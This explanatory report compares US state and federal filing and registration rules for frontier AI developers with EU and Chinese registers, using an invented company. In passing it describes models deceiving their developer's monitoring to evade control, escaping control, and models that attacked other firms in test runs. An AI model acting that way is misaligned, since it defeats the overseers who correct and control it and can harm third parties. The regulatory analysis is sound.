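# Filing and registration requirements for frontier AI developers and their safety certifications

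## What is a safety filing, and how does it differ from a licence?

A safety filing is a document in which an AI developer tells a public authority about the dangers of its models and the measures it takes against them. A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before acting, and the authority normally checks first that the applicant meets a standard. Licences are common in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. California and New York have so far chosen publication and filing instead of licences for the most capable AI models. A bill in Congress would extend that approach to the whole United States and add outside auditors.

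Several steps lie between publishing a web page and obtaining a licence. They are easy to confuse because each produces a document and can sound like official approval. They differ in who checks the document's content and in what a company may still do without it.

### The vocabulary of the laws

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shares most of its definitions word for word with California's Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, borrows heavily from the same definitions. It is not law; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

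All three start from the foundation model, a general-purpose system that learns from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

The threshold measures how much computing goes into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI by what the models might be able to do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for regulators and suggested very large training runs as a first way to identify the models that matter. Legislators adopted that measure, which can include harmless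 models and miss dangerous ones. California's legislature wrote in its findings that smaller developers might one day need a law of their own.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, but the laws define "large" differently. In New York and California, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is large if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that has spent billions on AI development but earned just over $50 million would therefore be large under the bill but not under the state laws. The bill also defines very large developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

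Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the federal bill adds cyber weapons and asks whether the help was publicly available);
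- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A "safety" filing under these laws covers a small part of what most people mean by safety. The definition would exclude ten separate incidents with forty victims each, discrimination, and any amount of bad medical advice.

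The substance of a safety filing is in two documents, the frontier AI framework and the transparency report. The framework is the company's own standing set of rules for catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act lists ten matters the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside testers, but the company sets the thresholds itself. The transparency report accompanies a particular release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the long technical document that companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the transparency report if it contains the same information.

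### One developer, five acts

This example uses an invented company, Brackwater AI. It is privately held, has an office in Manhattan, took in $800 million in 2026 and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. In March 2027 it wants to release a frontier model called Heron. Its staff have tested Heron and believe it gives no expert-level help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The example will follow this safety claim.

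Brackwater publishes its framework on its website and, on or before release day, a transparency report containing the sentence about biological weapons. No official reads either document before publication. Any check comes afterwards, from journalists, researchers, rivals or the state attorney general. The RAISE Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The act gives no one the power to pull Heron from the market, but if Brackwater publishes nothing, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

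Registration requires a different document, a disclosure statement that gives Brackwater's name, offices, principal owners and contacts. It does not include the sentence about biological weapons. The state office that receives the statement can find out whether an address is wrong or an owner is missing, and it can fine the company for false information, but it has no reason to assess Heron. Yet under New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), this is the only document without which Brackwater may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

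A filing gives a government office a document about risk. Every three months, or on another timetable agreed with the office, Brackwater must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, meaning use by its own staff and systems. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The office must review incident reports from developers. It must also keep the quarterly summaries secure and may pass them to other agencies, but the act does not require it to judge whether they are right. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review each such report. Review is still not approval, because neither text makes Brackwater wait for an answer. If Brackwater fails to file, it can face the same kind of civil penalty as it would for failing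 to publish a required web page.

So far Brackwater has made the claim as a company, and no individual has signed it. A certificate is a statement that a particular person or body signs as true and is accountable for. The RAISE Act does not require one for a safety claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, Brackwater would have to hire an independent auditor each year, and the lead auditor would sign the report to certify its results. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, and the fee could not depend on the findings. A company that skipped the audit would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

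The auditor conducts a compliance audit, checking whether Brackwater substantially followed its own framework. The auditor can certify that the company ran the biological-weapons tests it had promised to run, but does not assess whether those tests were good or whether Heron is safe to release. The bill gives the harder question of whether the safety measures are adequate to an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body. Only very large developers would have to retain an IVO, and Brackwater is too small to be covered by that requirement.

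Under a licensing system, Brackwater could not lawfully release Heron until an authority approved it. The company would submit an application with its test results, and officials would compare the evidence with a safety standard and then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The authority could also revoke a licence it had granted. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that a developer gets and keeps by showing that it meets a specified set of standards, much as a drug maker must get a product through testing before selling it. They also consider licences for development, since thieves could steal a model before release and staff may use it heavily inside the company. Whether governments should require licences is disputed, and Anderljung and colleagues thought them warranted only for the highest-risk activities.

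The FRONTIER Act does contain a true licence, but IVOs would apply for it rather than AI developers, so officials would judge the verifier in advance and not the model. Before an organisation could verify anybody, the Under Secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if, for instance, the plan proved materially misleading.

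### Why the registration duty looks like a licence

A law that forbids operating without a filing reads like a licensing law, and legal definitions reinforce that impression. The federal *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how agencies act, defines "license" to include a registration as well as a permit, a certificate or another form of permission, according to the National Archives' text. New York's administrative procedure law has almost the same list in LegalFix's copy. New York's filing duty starts only in 2027, so the courts have had no occasion to decide whether a disclosure statement counts as a license, though on a plain reading it might.

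A safety filing resembles a licence only in form. A licensing authority needs a standard that applicants can fail, and New York's section sets none for safety. It lists what a disclosure statement must identify, but gives the office no ground to reject a complete and accurate statement because the model is dangerous. Brackwater could register and release a reckless model the same day without violating this section, though it might violate other parts of the act.

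US regulation of medical devices uses both registration and clearance. A manufacturer must register its establishment with the regulator, the FDA, which says that the resulting database entry does not denote approval, clearance or authorisation of the facility or its devices. Clearance to sell is a separate process for the devices that need it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company that uses its registration number to create an impression of official approval commits misbranding, and the wording was the same in February 2026. The RAISE Act has no matching rule for its published list of developers. If Brackwater advertised itself as "registered with New York State for AI safety", the attorney general would have to argue that this was a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

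The penalty is also weaker than the wording suggests. The office can charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement, on top of any other penalty under the act. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.05% of Brackwater's revenue. The federal bill would set the penalty at $10,000 a day and, more importantly, let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to comply. If a judge ordered an unregistered developer to stop work until it filed, the duty would have real force, though the developer could resume work by filling in the form.

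This design is appealing in practice because a regulator can prove that a form is missing by checking a list, while proving that a model is dangerous takes experts and months of argument. The information required on the form can also expand. In New York, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the act separately allows the office to consider further reporting rules, including a requirement that developers submit their frameworks. Regulation could therefore turn a register of names into a register of developers' claims, although a developer might well contest how far that power extends.

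### What a register could be for

A register can do three jobs, and they need different contents.

A safety filing can identify developers. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, point to ordinary company registration, which makes a corporation visible and easier to sue because it must name an agent who can accept legal papers. The disclosure statement is nearly enough to identify developers. An official with a question about Heron knows whom to call, and the public can see which companies have declared themselves large frontier developers. Outsiders can also notice if a company that should be on the list is missing.

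A filing can also create a dated record of a developer's claims. The RAISE Act requires Brackwater to publish material changes to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But Brackwater controls its own website, so a reader who suspects an unannounced edit has to rely on someone having saved the old page. A dated copy held by an authority would show what Brackwater claimed about biological weapons on the day of release. That is useful even if no official assesses the claim, because a later investigator or court needs to know what the company stated before asking whether it was false.

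Letting others check the claims is the most demanding function of a filing, because it requires access and enough detail to test. Outsiders can't check a claim like "Heron gives no expert-level help" by itself, but they might be able to if the filing also described the tests, the version of the model and the results. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register the mechanism and results of their evaluations, along with the computing power and data behind each model, but would leave licensing and mandatory standards out of the register. The FRONTIER Act would have developers publish their release summaries in machine-readable form so that others can verify claims more easily.

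A secret filing can do one of the last two jobs without the other. New York exempts the quarterly risk summaries from its public-records law because they may reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. The office then has a fixed record of what Brackwater claimed about its internal use, but outside researchers cannot see those claims to test them.

Officials can do the checking instead, as in two older registers that McKernon and colleagues describe. In the European Union's chemicals system, suppliers must submit safety and toxicology data, which the European Chemicals Agency and national governments evaluate. In the US register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspectors confirm what registrants have disclosed. Unlike an office that only keeps a list of names and addresses, both systems need staff who can judge the quality of submissions and the legal right to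 investigate beyond the documents.

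## What must frontier developers file in New York, California and Illinois?

New York opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, and they have until 1 January 2027 to register. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and covers much of the same safety information, but it does not require registration. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds outside audits.

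New York and California require developers to publish nearly the same documents. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. Developers send the other documents to government offices, mostly in confidence, and the two states differ on which offices receive them and how quickly.

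### New York's disclosure statement

Under Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

The duty can begin well before a model's release. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count. The act doesn't define "develop" or "operate", but in ordinary English they cover training a model and running it for the company's own staff. Brackwater, our invented company, plans to release Heron in March 2027. If people in its Manhattan office are working on Heron in January, its statement is due that month.

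The RAISE Act covers frontier developers based in other states if they develop, deploy or operate their models at least partly in New York, according to National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act*. A Californian laboratory with customers in Buffalo therefore probably has to register, but a business that only buys an AI product does not. The act also exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership.

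A developer's status on 1 January 2027 will depend on its revenue for 2026. A company close to the $500 million threshold will have to estimate that figure, because the year will have only just ended. A developer must also count the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue group counts as large.

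The statement must give the developer's identity, every name it does business under, and the addresses of its principal place of business and each New York office, but not of offices or data centres elsewhere. The developer must have three people available as first, second and third contacts. The first contact is responsible for receiving questions from the office and other government bodies, but section 1428 does not make that person answerable for a model's safety.

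The ownership rules are more demanding, at least for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. A beneficial owner is the person who actually benefits from the shares, even if the share register names someone else. The list must also include anyone who held such a stake at any time in the previous five years. If the company or its parent trades on a stock exchange, the threshold rises to 50%. Brackwater would have to name its founders, its main investors and a fund that sold a 6% stake in 2024, while a listed rival of the same size with no majority shareholder would have no owner to name.

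The disclosure statement records the developer's identity and ownership. It is not a declaration of compliance with the RAISE Act, and the developer need not name its models, report how much computing power it used or attach its framework. News coverage can give the opposite impression by listing registration with the safety duties. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* did this in September 2026, although it used the correct name for the document. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* also describes a statement that identifies the developer.

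A developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else or the information it last reported changes materially. Private AI companies that frequently raise money may have to file much more often, since a funding round can create a new 5% owner. Brackwater would probably also have to file again if it moved its Manhattan office. Safety developments do not trigger renewal, so Brackwater could release Heron, discover that it has a dangerous capability and rewrite its framework without updating the statement.

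Under the rule on transfers, the company would have to file a new statement if it sold Heron, but the statement need not name any model, so the office could learn of the sale without learning what the company had sold.

### Who pays, and what the public can see

In New York, large developers must pay the costs of administering the whole act. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will divide all direct and indirect costs among them "in pro rata shares", including the cost of handling incident reports. The section sets no cap and no basis for calculating the shares, so the department could divide the costs by revenue, by number of models or equally.

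Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million, which covers computer systems and staff. If the department recovered all of it from eight companies in equal shares, each would owe $1.3 million, or about 0.16% of yearly revenue for Brackwater. The number of companies is a guess, and some of the budget may be for one-off costs, but the example suggests that registration will cost a company near the threshold much more than the staff time needed to fill in a form.

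The office must "maintain and publish a list of large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements". The same sentence excludes the contact details from publication, which makes the duty ambiguous. A list of company names would contain no contact details, so the exclusion makes more sense if the legislature expected the office to publish the statements themselves, including owners and addresses. But the text requires only a list of developers, and the office could comply by publishing just their names.

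The answer matters most for private companies, whose large investors the public may not know. If the office publishes only names, a journalist may still be able to get the rest through a request under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The act exempts incident reports and reports on internal-use risk from that law, but not disclosure statements. The office could refuse a request for Brackwater's statement only under one of the law's general exceptions, such as the one for personal privacy.

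### The portal and the office behind it

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the register. According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT administers the act and enforces some provisions against large developers, while the attorney general enforces others.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

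Because of this history, older summaries of New York's law can mislead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the law's scope depends on $100 million of spending on computing and its definition of harm starts at 100 deaths. Neither threshold is in the law that takes effect in January. The final version also replaces the first version's "safety and security protocol" with a framework and a transparency report.

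DIGIT had no full-time staff of its own until September, when the state appointed Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. He had been general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance and security company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment on 21 September, along with the governor's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". WRFA reported that existing staff of the financial regulator with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law and that more full-time employees would follow. The state had not settled the final size of the office, according to Finance.ua.

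The portal opened seven weeks after that first appointment. According to National Law Review, a company registers by setting up access, confirming that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submitting the disclosure information. The person filing therefore vouches only for their own right to file.

Two press reports, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site, noted two days after the launch that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company or anyone who has registered. Outsiders cannot browse the portal because it requires a login. Until the office publishes its list, the public has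 no official way to tell a company that has registered from one that is late or believes it is exempt. The section sets no deadline for publishing the list.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The centre will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, and more than 80 scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

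Engadget also identifies the centre's main weakness: it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The Paypers writes of frameworks "submitted by companies", but the act currently requires developers only to publish them. DIGIT could require submission by regulation. It may also pass confidential risk summaries to other government bodies, and a centre at a state university might qualify as one, though that would be a separate decision by DIGIT.

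### The safety information that New York receives

Developers send DIGIT two main kinds of information about risk. The first is a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers file every quarter. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance says the summary is due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If the first reporting period is January to March 2027, Brackwater's first summary is due on 30 April.

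These summaries cover models that the public documents may not cover. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but use by its own staff does not count as deployment. Brackwater could run a successor to Heron internally for a year, letting it write code and handle confidential data, without publishing a transparency report. Its framework would have to explain in general terms how the company manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Any findings about the successor would go to DIGIT in the quarterly summary, and the public would not see them.

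The New York Legislature's text requires a developer to send a summary of any assessment it has made, but does not separately require a new assessment each quarter. The duty is therefore narrower than WRFA's description of it as filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks". How often Brackwater assesses its internal models depends largely on its own framework. If the framework schedules one assessment a year, the company could argue that it has nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. DIGIT could respond by issuing rules or pressing companies for more frequent assessments. The act also sets no minimum length or level of technical detail for a summary.

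The second kind of safety filing is the report of a critical safety incident. Every frontier developer owes these reports, including one too small to register. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is a copy of the model);
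- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied Heron's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, Brackwater would have no duty under this section to report the theft, even though the stolen copy could later be used without the company's safeguards. Under this definition, DIGIT therefore gets early warning of deception but learns of other dangers only after they cause harm.

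The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore cannot wait until its investigation is finished, but it may send an amended report if it learns more. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That warning does not replace the report to DIGIT, as Infobae notes, citing the department's website.

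Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may choose whether to review their reports. An employee or outside researcher who believes that a company has failed to report something can therefore send the office that information, but it may go unread.

From 2028 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may add observations on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. WRFA calls this a public report, but the act requires the office to send it to the governor and legislative leaders and does not expressly require publication. A report without company names or trade secrets would still be easy to publish. If only two or three incidents occur in a year, readers may be able to guess which companies were involved, or the office may have to leave out so much that the report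 is not very informative.

A developer may also be able to report incidents under federal rules instead of New York's. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that wants to rely on it must declare this to the office and send New York copies of its federal incident reports when it files them. Failing to meet the federal standard would then violate the New York act. This could save companies from writing two versions of the same report while still giving the state the information.

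New York could use its power to share reports to keep other states informed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. The idea fits New York's choice of a financial regulator and would help states that have no filing law. However, it would also give more officials sensitive information, and the act requires DIGIT to limit access to its internal-use reports to authorised personnel.

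### California has filings but no register of developers

California's SB 53 requires developers to send confidential safety information to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Under SB 53, the office mainly receives and reviews reports, and the attorney general sues for penalties, although Davis Wright Tremaine's 2025 comparison calls the office California's enforcement body.

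SB 53 requires large developers to send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can choose the other schedule itself and inform the agency in writing, whereas in New York the office has to agree. California also exempts these summaries and developers' incident reports from its public-records law. The agency's yearly reports, which contain anonymised and aggregated information, start in 2027, a year before New York's.

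The deadlines differ most for incident reports. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. If Brackwater's engineers find good evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027 that Heron has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that raises catastrophic risk, the company must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 6 May, 72 hours later, and to California by 18 May. Brackwater will probably write one report for the New York deadline, send it to both states and add details later, so California may get the information sooner than it can require.

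SB 53 doesn't require a disclosure statement like New York's, so California's Office of Emergency Services has no standard list of the companies that should be reporting. If Brackwater sends California nothing for six months, the company may have fallen below the revenue threshold, made no internal assessment or ignored the law. California officials would have to find out which, starting with what the company has published. New York officials could start with the register and call the named contact.

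That advantage is limited because a company that wants to avoid the safety duties can also fail to register, and no one will notice its absence from the New York list unless they already suspect it belongs there. Revenue is often easy to estimate from news reports, but perhaps only the developer and its suppliers know how much computing power went into a model. Registration works best for well-known companies, which are also the ones officials could most easily contact without it.

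### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to California's and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers. Like the RAISE Act, it takes effect at the start of 2027.

The Illinois compliance audit would add a document that the developer does not write. In New York and California, an official who reads a summary of Brackwater's tests sees the company's own account of them. Like the audits in the federal FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit would check whether the company followed its own rules, which is easier if the rules are weak.

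How much outsiders learn from the audit depends on who can read the report. If only the company and a state office receive it, it can help officials decide whom to investigate. Publishing it would also let customers and researchers compare the auditor's findings with the company's own transparency report. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae says who receives the report or whether the public can read the findings.

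### Where each document goes

| State | Document | Recipient | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Disclosure statement | DIGIT | The office must publish a list of filers. The text is unclear on owners and addresses, and contacts stay private. |
| New York | Frontier AI framework | No filing; the developer publishes it online | Public, with permitted redactions |
| New York | Transparency report | No filing; the developer publishes it online | Public, with permitted redactions |
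| New York | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | DIGIT | Exempt from the public-records law |
| New York | Critical safety incident report | DIGIT | Exempt from the public-records law; anonymised totals go into a yearly report from 2028 |
| New York | 24-hour warning of imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No duty to publish |
| New York | Declaration that the developer will use federal incident rules | DIGIT | No duty to publish |
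| California | Frontier AI framework and transparency report | No filing; the developer publishes them online | Public, with permitted redactions |
| California | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public-records law |
| California | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public-records law; anonymised totals go into a yearly report from 2027 |
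| California | 24-hour warning of imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No duty to publish |
| Illinois | Independent compliance audit | Not named by The Paypers or Infobae | Not specified by either |

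## How do the European Union and China register AI models?

The European Union and China register AI products, whereas New York's disclosure statement identifies a company. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of the most powerful general-purpose models because the Act presumes that these models could cause large-scale harm. China requires a filing for AI services that could sway public opinion, regardless of how much computing went into them.

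The AI Act also creates a public database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring. This database covers different products than the notification requirement for powerful models does, and it requires different information.

### Notifying the Commission of a powerful model

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The American laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly, leaving out manipulation and threats to rights.

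A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. A laboratory with €20 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission but would not have to file anything in New York. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model that met the threshold cost tens of millions of euros at the time, and only a handful of companies were making such models. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

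The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Suppose that Brackwater had settled its plans for Heron's training run on 1 September 2026 and meant to sell the model in Europe. The run would take more than 10^26 operations, so Brackwater would have known that day that Heron would pass the EU threshold, and its notice would have been due by 15 September. The Commission would have learned of Heron about six months before its release. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission too, according to its *General FAQ*.

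The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which is evidence about computing. Article 52 doesn't require test results or a description of safeguards.

A developer may add an argument that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must assess the argument, and if it finds the evidence too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. Brackwater could attach the tests behind its claim that Heron gives no expert-level help with biological weapons. The argument would probably fail, because those tests would not show whether Heron could carry out cyberattacks or escape its developer's control. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require the developer to wait for one.

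The Commission can also designate a model that a developer should have reported but didn't, if it learns of one. It can designate smaller models as well, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria in an annex to the act. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

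### A list without known names

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A search in November 2026 found no official copy of the list.

A list might be slow to appear, or short when it does, for a few reasons. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document, the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designating models. That alone should not hold up the list, because a model above the computing threshold falls into the class without a designation. The transition period may matter more, since the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that developers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to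 comply. A company could also argue that the name of an unreleased model is a trade secret.

The closest thing to a set of names is a public statement by the independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models. It gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of models with systemic risk. Both were released before August 2025, so even they could legally be missing from a list today.

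### Where the EU's safety information goes

Once a model is classified, its developer must assess and reduce the risks. The developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, or by other adequate means. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its main document about a single model is the safety and security model report, which the developer writes for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

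A model report covers one model, like a transparency report under the RAISE Act, but the developer sends it to the regulator instead of posting it on a public website. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models, not the reports about them, so a reader could learn from the list that Heron is in the class but not what Brackwater had claimed about biological weapons.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to test such claims. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training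 data. A developer can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other firms during test runs. The public learned whom the AI Office was questioning from news about an investigation, not from a register.

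It is debatable how much the AI Office can conclude from the answers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. If she is right, an official could read Brackwater's entire report on Heron, find it accurate, and still not know whether a stricter developer would have kept testing. That is a good reason to want the choices on record, though the objection is weaker against a regulator that can run its own evaluations.

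### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model such as Heron becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface and applies it to a particular task. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of their use, and the sensitive areas include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. If a software firm in Lyon built a tool on Heron for sorting job applications, the firm would have to register the tool in the EU database. Brackwater would separately notify the Commission about Heron.

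Before putting its tool on the market, the firm must make sure that it meets the act's requirements, including those for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In a 2024 review of AI registers, the research group Convergence Analysis described the database as a "fairly lightweight layer of tracking" that seemed to serve mainly as a contact directory. An entry therefore shows that the Lyon firm regards its tool as high-risk and says it is ready for sale, but not that an official agrees.

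The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The database is unlikely to hold much before then. In its proposal for the package, the European Commission also wanted to reduce the registration requirements for systems that work in a sensitive area but do a task that isn't high-risk, perhaps a tool that only reformats CVs. This change would matter because developers themselves first judge whether a task is high-risk, and a public entry is one of the few ways outsiders can notice a doubtful judgement.

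### How a Chinese service gets its number

China built its register through three sets of rules. The first, on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what appears in a video feed or a shopping app, took effect in March 2022. Rules on synthetic text, images and voices followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. All three use the same test, which is whether a service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The law firm Han Kun writes in an April 2026 guide that recommendation services that meet this test must both file their algorithm and carry out a security assessment.

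If a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot, it has to make two filings.

- The algorithm filing records the company's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment report. Convergence Analysis gives the deadline as ten days after release.
- The generative AI filing starts at the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and ends with the national office, which adds the chatbot to its published list.

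After that, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number in the product or on its details page, so users can see the number without visiting a government website. Neither the EU notification nor New York's register has a similar requirement.

If a travel agency uses the Hangzhou company's model in its booking app, the agency doesn't need a national filing, because the model already has one. The agency registers the app with the local office and shows which filed model it uses.

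*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a Cyberspace Administration of China notice dated 20 November, gives the latest official count. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that draw on filed models. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The national register grew by 497 services in ten months, more than the 446 it gained in all of 2025, and local registrations more than doubled.

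These totals don't measure how many frontier models China has. They match neither the number of models nor the number of companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). One company can file several services, and the register includes both large chatbots and phone features. Seven phone services completed the filing in July, including those of Apple, Huawei and Samsung. A very large model used only by a laboratory's own engineers would probably not appear, because it would have no public to influence. The same model could rank near the top of the list under the EU's test.

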